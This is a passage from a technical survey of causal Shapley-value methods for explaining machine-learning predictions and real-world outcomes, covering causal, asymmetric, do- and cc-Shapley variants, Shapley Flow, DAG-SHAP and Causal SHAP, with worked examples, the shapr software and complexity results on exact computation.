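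Shapley's theorem covers any value function, so all four axioms hold for this one:

- Efficiency: v(N) is the prediction, because the intervention sets every feature, and v(∅) is the average prediction.
- Linearity: the distribution of the absent features depends on the causes and not on f. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its average output for each coalition is the same weighted sum of theirs.
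- Null player: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the expected prediction, either through the model or through other features.
- Symmetry: all orders still have equal weight.

Causal Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as conditional values can, but only if changing that feature would change one the model uses.

### Direct and indirect effects

Setting a feature can change the prediction in two ways. The model receives a new value for that feature, and other features may shift in response. Heskes and colleagues separate the two effects within each order. Let P be the features before i and R the features after it. The contribution of i is

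E[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) | do(x_P, x_i)] − E[f(x_P, X_i, X_R) | do(x_P)]

where do(x_P) is short for do(X_P = x_P). Now consider an intermediate quantity, E[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) | do(x_P)]. Here the model receives the actual value of i, but the features in R have not yet responded to it. Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the contribution into two parts:

direct effect = E[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) | do(x_P)] − E[f(x_P, X_i, X_R) | do(x_P)]

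indirect effect = E[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) | do(x_P, x_i)] − E[f(x_P, x_i, X_R) | do(x_P)]

In the bike-rental example, the model is f = 10 x2, the season is x1 = 2, the temperature is x2 = 3, and the expected temperature in a given season is 0.5 x1. Suppose we add season first, starting from an expected prediction of 0. Setting the season to 2 without letting the temperature respond leaves the expected prediction at 0, because the model doesn't use season. Once the temperature responds, its mean rises to 1 and the expected prediction rises to 10. Season therefore has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 10. Setting the temperature to 3 then raises the prediction from 10 to 30, a direct effect of 20.

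If temperature comes first, it has a direct effect of 30, and season adds nothing because the temperature is already fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives season an indirect effect of 5 and temperature a direct effect of 25.

With marginal values, intervening on a feature never changes the distribution of the absent features, so the two terms in the indirect effect are equal and only direct effects remain. A genetic marker that influences a disease only through a protein level would get an attribution of zero in a model that uses the protein level, even if the marker were the root cause.

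Conditional values can be split in the same way, by observing the feature's value instead of intervening to set it. Their "indirect effect" can then include correlations that don't come from the feature's own effects.

### Four structures with the same data

Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on four causal structures that produce identical observational data. The numbers in the running example fit all four, but the features need different names in different structures because temperature does not cause season.

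- Chain: X1 affects X2. X1 is season, X2 is temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals.
- Fork: X2 affects X1. X1 is temperature, X2 is season, and the model predicts hotel occupancy.
- Hidden common cause: a genetic predisposition causes both obesity (X1) and sleep apnea (X2). The model predicts hours of sleep.
- Mutual influence: obesity and sleep apnea affect each other, and the model again predicts hours of sleep.

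Under every method, v(∅) = 0 and v is 30 whenever the coalition contains X2. The methods differ only in v({X1}), which is either 0 or 10, and in which orders they include. If v({X1}) is 0, the attributions to X1 and X2 are (0, 30) in both orders. If it is 10, they are (10, 20) with X1 first and (0, 30) with X2 first, which average to (5, 25).

| Method | Chain | Fork | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
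|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Conditional | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 10, 20 | 0, 30 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |
| Causal | 5, 25 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 5, 25 |
| Asymmetric causal | 10, 20 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 | 5, 25 |

Marginal Shapley values do not account for changes in X2 caused by X1, so v({X1}) is always 0. They therefore omit the indirect effect of X1 in the chain and under mutual influence.

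Conditional values depend only on the observed data, so v({X1}) is always 10. They credit X1 even in the fork and hidden-common-cause cases, where setting X1 would not change X2.

Asymmetric conditional values use the same v but leave out some orders. In the chain and the fork, season comes first and gets the full 10, and temperature then adds nothing. In the other two structures, neither feature has to come first, so the values equal the conditional ones.

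Causal values set v({X1}) to 10 only where changing X1 would change X2. Also restricting the order changes the result only in the chain, where season gets all of the indirect effect instead of half. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two may depend on context. The symmetric version is safer when the analyst is unsure whether a weak causal link exists, because its values approach the marginal ones as the link's strength falls to zero, without the jump seen in asymmetric values in the XOR example.

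Causal and conditional values agree in the chain only because this model does not use season. Suppose instead that f = 5 x1 + 10 x2, so the prediction is 40, and that the expected season given the temperature is E[X1 | x2] = x2. Observing a temperature of 3 suggests a date nearer midsummer, which raises the conditional v({temperature}) to 30 + 15 = 45. Setting the temperature gives no information about the date, so the causal value is 30. For season alone, both methods give 20. The conditional attributions are therefore 7.5 for season and 32.5 for temperature, while the causal attributions are 15 and 25, so the conditional method gives less credit to the cause and more to its effect.

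*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) analyzes a chain in which X affects M and M affects Y. One of its models predicts M as 0.5X + 0.5Y. When X and Y both equal 1, the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.5. The causal Shapley values are 0.375 for X and 0.125 for Y, while the conditional Shapley values are 0.306 and 0.194. Y receives credit even though it has no effect on M, because causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction, and the model uses Y. Explaining M itself would require do-Shapley values, which apply the same construction to a real-world outcome.

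### From a partial causal order to probabilities

Computing v(S) requires the distribution of the absent features after an intervention, but analysts usually have only observational data. If they know the complete causal graph and no hidden variable affects more than one feature, they can estimate this distribution from the data. They draw each absent feature from its observed distribution given its direct causes, using the set value of any cause in the coalition.

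Few analysts know the complete graph. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask for less:

1. Sort the features into groups, with causes in earlier groups than their effects. Features with no known order between them go in the same group.
2. For each group with more than one feature, state whether the correlations that earlier groups do not explain come from a hidden common cause (confounding) or from mutual influence.

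The result is a causal chain graph, with arrows between groups and undirected links within them. Heskes and colleagues use the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus to turn interventions on this graph into ordinary conditional probabilities. The analyst checks on the graph whether each rule applies.

- Rule 1 removes an observation that gives no further information about the outcome.
- Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation when the variable is related to the outcome only through its own effects.
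- Rule 3 removes an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

As Sijben notes, these rules are complete. If they cannot remove the do-operator from an expression, observational data and the graph are not enough to determine its value.

The proof starts by writing the distribution of the absent features as a product with one factor for each group, conditional on everything in earlier groups. Each factor then goes through four steps:

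1. Rule 1 removes earlier groups that do not affect this group directly, since its direct causes already carry their information.
2. Rule 3 removes interventions on later groups, which cannot affect this one, and on earlier groups that act only through its direct causes.
3. Rule 2 turns interventions on the direct causes into observations.
4. Only interventions on the group's own known members remain. If the group is confounded, setting one member does not affect the others, so rule 3 removes these interventions. If the members influence one another, rule 2 turns them into observations.

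Multiplying the factors gives the theorem:

P(X_absent | do(X_S = x_S)) = the product, over all confounded groups, of P(absent members | direct causes) × the product, over all other groups, of P(absent members | direct causes, known members)

Step 3 fails if a hidden variable affects features in two groups. The method therefore assumes that any dependence between groups comes from the earlier group's effect on the later one.

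Marginal and conditional values are special cases of causal Shapley values. If all the features form one confounded group, the theorem gives the marginal distribution, so marginal values also describe real-world interventions when hidden common causes account for every correlation. If the features form one group in which they influence each other, it gives the conditional distribution. If there are no confounded groups, keeping only the feature orders that match the causal order gives the asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues.

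The published pseudocode does not quite match the theorem for confounded groups. The theorem keeps the correlations among a group's absent members, because their hidden cause still links them, but the pseudocode draws these members independently. This can change v(S) when the model contains interactions, although it has no effect for a linear model.

For features that influence each other, Heskes and colleagues also assume an equilibrium in which fixing one feature at a value gives the others the same distribution as observing that value. Ordinary feedback equations do not have this property. Suppose that obesity equals half of apnea plus independent noise, and apnea equals half of obesity plus independent noise of the same size. Raising obesity by one unit from outside raises expected apnea by 0.5. Without an intervention, a one-unit difference in obesity predicts a difference of 0.8 in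 apnea, because apnea also contributes to obesity, so conditional probabilities would overstate the effect of the intervention.

### Bike rentals in Washington

The main experiment used daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Heskes and colleagues trained XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days. The seven features were the number of days since January 2011 (the trend), the sine and cosine of the time of year, the temperature, how warm the air felt, the wind speed and the humidity.

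They grouped these as trend, season and weather, the causal order that *shapr* later reused, and declared confounding for the season group and mutual influence for the weather group. Suppose the coalition contains only the cosine. According to Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to the software, each sample then takes three steps:

1. Draw a trend value from its ordinary distribution.
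2. Draw the sine given the trend, ignoring the known cosine because the group is confounded.
3. Draw the four weather features together, given the trend, the cosine and the sine.

The program runs the model on each completed set of features and averages the outputs to estimate v(S). Olsen used 1,000 samples for most of the calculations.

Marginal values attributed the seasonal pattern almost entirely to temperature, while causal values attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to the season.

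Heskes and colleagues then compared two days in 2012 with similar temperatures.

| | October 10 | December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 13 °C | 13.27 °C |
| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |
| Temperature for the time of year | low | high |

Olsen's code uses October 9 for the first day. The marginal explanations were nearly the same for both days because they compare each temperature with the yearly average. Asymmetric conditional values put most of the emphasis on season. Causal values credited both season and temperature and gave the two days different explanations, which Heskes and colleagues considered the most sensible result.

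The comparison left out ordinary conditional values. When Olsen repeated it with all five methods, the conditional values were "extremely similar" to the causal ones. The two calculations agree when the coalition contains the season and the trend but no weather, because the weather has the same distribution whether the season is observed or set. They can differ when the coalition contains weather but not season, but this seems to have mattered little in this model. The experiment therefore shows the effect of accounting for the link between season and temperature, but provides no evidence that intervention gives better explanations than observation. A fork or a hidden common cause would have been a better test, because the two methods disagree in those cases even in the simplest model.

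In a smaller experiment, a network with five hidden units predicted whether patients had dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Its seven features included age, education, a genetic risk factor called APOE4 and several biological markers. Heskes and colleagues placed APOE4 before amyloid beta, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, in the causal order. Causal and marginal values were similar because the features were only weakly related. Asymmetric causal values gave more weight to APOE4 because all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta was assigned to APOE4.

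### The Gaussian assumption

Even with the theorem, the analyst must estimate conditional distributions. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features were multivariate Gaussian, except for gender and APOE4 in the dementia data, which take only a few values. Under a Gaussian distribution, the expected value of one feature can change only linearly with another.

The Gaussian assumption fits the bike data poorly. Olsen's code calculates the sine and cosine from the day number, so the trend determines the season exactly. But over two complete years, the linear correlation between the day number and the cosine is about zero, so a Gaussian model samples the cosine almost independently of the day number. This error affects how credit is divided between trend and season.

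Olsen's results for asymmetric conditional values fit this account. The Gaussian method gave smaller attributions to the trend, and more negative ones to the cosine, than two more flexible methods. But a more accurate distribution would not necessarily give a more useful explanation. If the trend determines the season, setting the trend to its value on a July day also sets the season, so the two features no longer represent separate causes. Calculating the trend from the year alone would reduce this overlap.

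### Software and computing time

The original program, CauSHAPley, supported only the Gaussian method. The 2025 version of *shapr*, a package for the R programming language with a Python wrapper, extends causal values to several others. These include a Gaussian copula, decision trees that sample from similar training cases, and a neural network that learns to fill in any set of missing features. Users choose the type of Shapley value with three settings:

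| Setting | What the user supplies |
|---|---|
| `causal_ordering` | The groups of features, from causes to effects |
| `confounding` | Whether each group has a hidden common cause |
| `asymmetric` | Whether to exclude orders that put effects before causes |

The package also has regression methods, which predict the model's output directly from the known features. These work for conditional values, including asymmetric ones, but not for causal values, which require samples from the distribution after an intervention.

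Causal values take longer to compute because each sample can involve several draws in sequence. In one of Olsen's timing tests, temperature and perceived temperature counted as a single feature, leaving 64 coalitions. With the Gaussian method, explaining 144 days took 4.8 seconds for conditional values and 15.4 seconds for causal ones. Excluding the orders that put effects before causes cut the causal time to 1.5 seconds. The package's developers recommend the Gaussian or copula method when computing time matters and the data allow it, and the neural network otherwise.

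*CAGE* (2024) adapts the same sampling method to measure the importance of features across a whole dataset. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2022) applies causal Shapley values to a neural network that controls a robot. In the talk *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur, one of the method's developers, cites two health studies, one on socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 and the other on deaths among dialysis patients.

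### Where the graph comes from

In the four-structure table, changing only the causal assumptions moves the causal attributions from (5, 25) to (0, 30), and analysts cannot tell from the data which assumption is correct. They also have to describe each group as either confounded or mutually influential, when both may be true. For example, obesity and sleep apnea could affect each other and also share a genetic cause.

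*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tested the effect of graph errors on census data. Adding or removing a single non-critical arrow often left the attributions almost unchanged, with a correlation above 0.97 between the old and new scores. Removing critical arrows or disconnecting the graph changed them more. These attributions were based on weighted feature orders, so the results may not apply to causal values, where an arrow also changes v(S). *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), which computes effects of intervention, lists sensitivity to a wrong graph among its limitations.

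A reasonable precaution is to repeat the calculation with several plausible graphs. According to Bucur, the COVID-19 study did this with three partial graphs. If a feature's attribution varies greatly between graphs, the analyst should report the range instead of choosing one result.

Other researchers try to learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this and also estimates the strength of each feature's total effect on the outcome. It multiplies a feature's Shapley contributions by that feature's share of all the effects, then rescales the scores so that they sum correctly. Despite the similar name, these scores are not causal Shapley values. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it heavily. This could hide the kind of mistake an auditor wants to find, such as a hospital model's reliance on which scanner took an image.

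### Do causal values match human explanations?

Heskes and colleagues argue that causal values suit the way people explain events. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's 1986 norm theory, in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would normally have happened. For a temperature of 13 degrees in December, a normal alternative is a colder December day, not an average day of the year.

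Psychological theories support both causal versions, so they do not settle which to use. Heskes and colleagues link symmetric values to a theory, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, that people judge causes by considering several possible scenarios. They also cite work by Barbara Spellman suggesting that people tend to credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favors asymmetric values. In the bike example, the first theory supports (5, 25) and the second supports (10, 20).

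The paper did not test whether people understand a model better when they see causal Shapley values, though it called for a user study. No published study appears to have tested these values with users since. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared SHAP with an interactive causal diagram, but exploring a diagram is quite different from reading a list of scores.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight other Shapley variants in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. They left out causal values because these require generative models or assumptions that often do not suit systems that must respond within milliseconds. None of the variants made participants' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. An explanation that feels natural could also raise confidence without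 improving accuracy, so a study of causal values would need to measure the quality of people's decisions as well as their preferences.

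## 2020 to 2026: crediting causal links and real-world outcomes

Causal Shapley values give each feature one score, which can combine effects that reach the prediction by different routes. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) instead gives credit to the edges (arrows) of the causal graph. An edge carries one feature's value to another feature or to the model. If the edge is removed, the receiving feature or model keeps using the first feature's value from a reference input.

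In the bike-rental example, the model is f = 10 x2, the season is 2 and the temperature is 3. Season accounts for 1 degree of that temperature, and other influences, such as the day's wind, account for the remaining 2. With a reference input of zero for everything, the edges get these scores:

| Edge | Credit |
|---|---|
| season → temperature | 10 |
| other influences → temperature | 20 |
| season → model | 0 |
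| temperature → model | 30 |

The credit flowing into temperature, 10 + 20, equals the credit flowing out of it.

### Boundaries and axioms

A boundary divides the graph, with all the original causes on one side and the output on the other. Everything on the output side is treated as the model, and the edges that cross the boundary are its inputs. If the boundary is just before the model, the crossing edges get credits of 0 for season and 30 for temperature, which are the marginal Shapley values. If it is just after the original causes, season's edges get 10 and the other influences get 20, which match the asymmetric values. Wang and colleagues therefore see the dispute over removing features as partly a disagreement about where the model begins.

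Shapley Flow covers all boundaries at once. Efficiency requires the edges crossing any boundary to sum to the prediction minus the reference output. Linearity carries over unchanged, and an edge that never changes the output gets zero. A new axiom, boundary consistency, requires an edge to have the same credit under every boundary it crosses. Wang and colleagues prove that only one method satisfies all four:

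1. Start with every feature at its reference value.
2. Choose an edge out of an original cause and send the actual value along it.
3. Update the feature at the other end, then send its new value along one of its own edges, and so on until the change reaches the output.
4. Credit the change in output to every edge on that path.
5. Go back to the most recent feature with unused edges and repeat.

The final scores average over all the orders in which each feature's edges can be chosen. Finishing one path before starting the next keeps the credit consistent across boundaries.

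Edge scores can reveal effects that cancel. Suppose the model is f = 10 x2 − 5 x1, so the prediction is 20. Season now adds 10 through temperature and subtracts 10 directly, which makes its asymmetric value zero.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in census data when they explained an income prediction for a 30-year-old by comparison with a 39-year-old. Marginal, conditional and asymmetric Shapley values all made age look unimportant, but Shapley Flow showed that age had opposite effects along different edges of the causal graph. Averaged over 1,000 people, the direct effects of age and sex also had the opposite sign to their indirect effects.

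Wang and colleagues also examined a model of survival trained on health records from 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, age had a conditional score of −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk of death. The score was negative because the person's magnesium level suggested an age above 40, so learning the true age lowered the expected risk. The marginal score was 0.10 and the asymmetric score was 0.16. Wang and colleagues drew the health graph themselves and used a census graph similar to Frye and colleagues' graph. They call both oversimplified, so the edge scores illustrate the method but are weak evidence about health or income.

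### Intervening on one edge at a time

Edge scores do not add up neatly by feature. In the bike example, season's outgoing edges total 10 and temperature's total 30, but the prediction is 30, because the 10 that passes through temperature counts twice. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, proposed DAG-SHAP to avoid this. (A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a causal graph without feedback loops.)

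DAG-SHAP fixes the value that a feature passes along one edge without changing its other edges. It adds edges in every order that places a feature's incoming edges before its outgoing ones, then averages each edge's marginal contribution across these orders. A feature's score is the total for its outgoing edges. In the bike example, season → temperature gets 10 and temperature → model gets only the remaining 20, so season scores 10 and temperature scores 20.

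Sun and colleagues object that intervening on a whole feature mixes what comes from its causes with what the feature itself adds. In their example, X1 and a noise term N are each uniform between 0 and 1, and X2 = X1 + N. The output is the larger of X1 and X2, and the case to explain has X1 = 1 and X2 = 2. Setting X2 to 2 before X1 is known credits X2 with the whole rise in the output, including the part that comes from X1.

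The paper reports causal Shapley values of 3/4 and 5/4, and DAG-SHAP values of 3/2 and 1/2. These figures use a starting output of 0 but average over N in later steps. Starting from the average output of 1, as the method's definition requires, gives causal Shapley values of 1/4 and 3/4, and DAG-SHAP values of 1/2 each. DAG-SHAP still gives the cause, X1, more credit than causal Shapley values do, but X1 no longer gets more than the other feature.

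Asymmetric values also give 1/2 each here. Sun and colleagues object that these values always place a cause before its effects in the ordering, so the cause never gets credit for its interaction with them. If the model multiplies X1 by X2 instead, asymmetric values are 0.92 for X1 and 0.5 for X2. DAG-SHAP gives 1 and 0.42, because it allows X1's direct edge to the model to come after X2's.

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark by splitting each cause into one copy per outgoing edge and adding up the copies' asymmetric causal values. On synthetic data with four features and a neural network, DAG-SHAP's mean absolute error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal values, 31.02 for conditional, 58.75 for causal and 78.92 for asymmetric. DAG-SHAP also came closest to the benchmark on census and wage data, with both neural networks and tree ensembles. But DAG-SHAP itself splits features by edge,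 so these tests show that its sampling works but not that its definition is right.

The tests did not include Shapley Flow, on the grounds that it credits only features with no causes of their own. But in practice Wang and colleagues attach a separate noise source to each feature, like the "other influences" in the bike example, so the comparison would have been possible.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

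These methods all explain a model that an analyst can run on any input. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) is instead about explaining real-world outcomes. In its example, a streaming company wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs contribute to keeping customers. The company cannot enter new values for these factors and read off whether a customer would stay, as it could with a model.

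A do-Shapley value is the Shapley value of

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

where Y is the outcome itself. The formula is the one for causal Shapley values with Y in place of f(X). Jung and colleagues prove that it is the only measure with four properties:

- Perfect assignment: the contributions sum to the expected outcome when every feature is set, measured from the average outcome.
- Causal irrelevance: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other features are also set.
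- Causal symmetry: two features get equal credit if setting either has the same effect on Y alongside every set of the others.
- Causal approximation: the contributions of any group of features should add up to roughly the expected outcome when that group is set. Formally, they minimize a weighted squared error over all groups, much as in KernelSHAP.

It is hard to find v(S) without running experiments. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and observational data determine it. In the seaside hotel example, occupancy is 82% on warm days, but warming the air would leave it at 70%. An analyst with data on temperature and occupancy but not season could not discover this, because the same data would fit a town where warmth itself attracts guests.

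Do-Shapley values require the causal effect of every coalition of features, and checking separately whether each effect can be calculated takes exponential time. Jung and colleagues found a single condition that covers all coalitions and takes time proportional to n³ to check. It requires that no hidden common cause, or chain of them, link a feature to Y or to another feature that it affects directly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a graph that fails it may still allow the calculation. Later work, including *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), makes both the check and the calculation faster.

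Jung and colleagues estimate each v(S) in three ways. With season recorded, the hotel example shows how they work:

- Regression predicts occupancy for warm days in each season, then averages over the seasons: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70%.
- Inverse probability weighting uses only the warm days and weights each by 1 divided by the chance of warmth in its season. Summer days count 1.25 times and winter days 5 times. Warm summer days are 40% of the year and warm winter days 10%, so both seasons end up with a weight of 0.5, and the average is again 70%.
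- Double machine learning combines the two, so that errors in one can be corrected by the other. It converges to the right answer if either the outcome model or the probability model is accurate.

The full estimator applies permutation sampling to these estimates of v(S). In simulations with three features and up to 1,000 cases, the combined estimator still converged when Jung and colleagues deliberately misspecified one of its two parts. On synthetic data from three graphs, its feature rankings were similar to those based on the true values, with rank correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93, compared with −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values.

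### A breakfast before the blood test

Jung and colleagues assume that the outcome, Y, comes last in the causal order. In medical diagnosis, the outcome often comes first, because a disease causes the measurements doctors use to detect it. Researchers call such prediction problems anti-causal.

Martin and Haufe give an example with two features. A patient who may have diabetes eats breakfast before a blood test. Carbohydrates (C, in grams) and diabetes (Y, 0 or 1) both raise the glucose reading:

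G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrates average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes regardless of what they eat.

For example, suppose a patient ate 100 grams at breakfast and has a reading of 145. The expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. The actual reading is exactly halfway between, so the best prediction stays at 15%. Someone who saw only the reading and assumed an ordinary breakfast would put the probability at 81%.

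The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is therefore (0 + (15 − 81))/2 = −33 percentage points, and that of glucose is +33. Breakfast gets a large negative score because it corrects the glucose reading, which makes it what statisticians call a suppressor variable. It has no causal link to diabetes, and the two are statistically associated only once glucose is known, because glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Given a high reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes a less likely explanation.

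Causal Shapley values keep this effect. Setting glucose to 145 by intervention leaves breakfast at its usual distribution, and the model's average output rises to about 86%. Breakfast's value is then (0 + (15 − 86))/2, or about −35 points. Do-Shapley values are zero for both features because neither eating breakfast nor changing the glucose level causes diabetes in this example.

Martin and Haufe call the negative score for breakfast false. It is false as a statement about diabetes, but it describes the model correctly, because a larger breakfast lowers the prediction when the glucose reading stays the same. The do-Shapley answer is also correct, though it is useless to a doctor who wants to know which measurement indicates the disease.

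### cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley (short for causal context), observes the feature whose importance is in question and intervenes on the others. Its marginal contributions are

E[Y | X_i, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

averaged with the usual Shapley weights. Observing glucose still gives information about diabetes. Setting glucose from outside cuts the arrows into it, so learning about breakfast afterward reveals nothing.

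| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −33 | 33 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley | −35 | 35 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 33 | 33 |

In the last row, the prediction equals the baseline, but the cc-Shapley scores sum to 33 points, so the method gives up the efficiency axiom. When it scores a feature, it treats that feature differently from the rest, and no single value function v(S) underlies all the scores. The scores measure how each feature relates to the outcome and do not divide up a prediction.

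A feature that the causal graph separates completely from the outcome always gets zero attribution. Scoring each feature by itself would also guarantee this, but it would miss combinations such as XOR, where neither feature is informative about the outcome on its own.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features. They measured how the coefficient of one feature changed when a second was added as context. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. For this test, they used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to infer the causal graph from the data instead of supplying it, which is possible when effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian.

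In a second synthetic example, a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes, and both raised blood sugar. Conditional values gave high BMI a negative score, whereas cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one. The last test used real measurements of eight proteins to predict the level of one of them, PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave another protein, PKC, a mixed or negative role, although PKC alone had a slight positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. No true scores exist for the proteins, so this result shows that the method behaves as designed on real data, but not that its scores are more accurate.

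The method fits two models for every feature and every context, which limits it to small problems. It also assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. Finally, it assumes that each variable means the same thing in every case, so it can't be applied to raw pixels.

### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* estimates the causal graph instead of requiring one as input. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent once some set of the others is known. The algorithm next identifies colliders from the pattern of dependence they leave, and uses them to work out the direction of as many links as it can. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each effect, and Causal SHAP uses those strengths to weight the Shapley contributions.

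In a synthetic test, smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and both led people to drink coffee, which had no effect on the risk. In the reported example, KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95 and Causal SHAP gave it zero. Causal SHAP's weighting guarantees that zero once the algorithm has found the right graph. For smoking and stress, the reference scores came from running SHAP without coffee. The errors printed as RMSE are sums of squared errors. Converted to RMSE, they are 0.09 for Causal SHAP and 0.90 for the next best method.

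Causal SHAP's advantage nearly disappeared on real medical data. The test added features to the input in order of their scores and measured how well the model separated patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and conditional values scored 0.8589. On colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 and KernelSHAP scored 0.6263. Both differences are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

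Graph discovery can go wrong in several ways. For example, given only data on season and temperature, the PC algorithm would detect a link but not its direction. Season would then have an effect of 0.5 on temperature in one possible graph and 0 in the other. Causal SHAP would average these to 0.25, which is wrong for both graphs.

The PC algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. If a genetic predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnea, the algorithm may draw a link between them that does not exist. Small samples cause the opposite error, because the algorithm deletes a real link when its test misses a weak dependence. The bowel study had 31 features and only 294 training cases. Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature with no path to the outcome, so deleting the wrong link can remove a feature from the explanation.

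### How much each method needs to know

| Method | What it explains | Causal knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley | prediction | a partial order of the features |
| Causal Shapley | prediction | a partial order of groups, and whether each group is confounded |
| Shapley Flow | prediction, by edge | the full graph, and a function that produces each feature from its causes |
| DAG-SHAP | prediction, by edge and then by feature | the full graph, and each feature's distribution given its causes |
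| do-Shapley | outcome | the full graph, including where hidden common causes lie |
| cc-Shapley | association with the outcome | the full graph, with no hidden common causes |
| Causal SHAP | prediction, weighted by effects on the outcome | none supplied, but it assumes no hidden common causes |

Do-Shapley values can still be estimated when some causes are hidden, provided that every coalition's effect remains identifiable. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* adds that every combination of values must have some chance of occurring, since data cannot show the effect of a combination that never occurs.

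Explaining why one particular outcome happened can require more than a causal graph. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Suppose that half the applicants are men and, independently, half have good credit, so the bank approves 25%. Setting either gender to female or credit to bad lowers approval to zero, so gender and credit each get a do-Shapley value of −12.5 percentage points, even though the bank never checked Alice's credit. The paper's alternative gives gender the larger share by holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. This requires a causal model detailed enough to simulate what would have happened to her if she had been a man.

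## 2020 to 2025: proofs of when exact computation is hard

Causal knowledge can help decide what v(S) should be, but n features still have 2^n coalitions. Linear models have a shortcut that avoids evaluating every coalition, and in 2020 it was unclear which other models had one. Computer scientists have since proved that some common models do and that others almost certainly don't.

### What "hard" means

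An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, such as whether some setting of the variables makes a logic formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Such an algorithm would prove that P = NP, which few researchers expect. #P is the class of corresponding counting problems, such as how many settings make the formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

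Worst-case hardness means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is exact for every model of a given type. Exact values may still be easy to compute for a particular model, and approximations may still be good. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that solvers for one family of NP-hard problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

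In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with an algorithm for the NP-hard problem 3-SAT. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. The hardness results below still hold because none of them assumed that hypothesis, but they are now weaker evidence that exact computation takes fully exponential time.

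### As hard as computing an average

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, first considered independent features, for which marginal and conditional values are the same. They proved that computing a model's Shapley values is then as hard as computing its average output, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for either gives one for the other.

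One direction follows from efficiency. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting them from the prediction leaves the average.

An example from *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the other direction, which is less obvious. A conference accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. Each of the four features is present in half of all papers, independently of the others. The paper to explain has every feature except a deep result, so the conference accepts it and f = 1.

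To score "new framework", we need the total gain from adding it to all coalitions of each size. With n features there are only n such totals, although they cover 2^(n − 1) coalitions. The proof finds them by choosing coalitions at random:

1. Pick a number z. Let each other feature join the coalition with probability z/(1 + z) and take its actual value. If it doesn't join, draw its value from the usual distribution.
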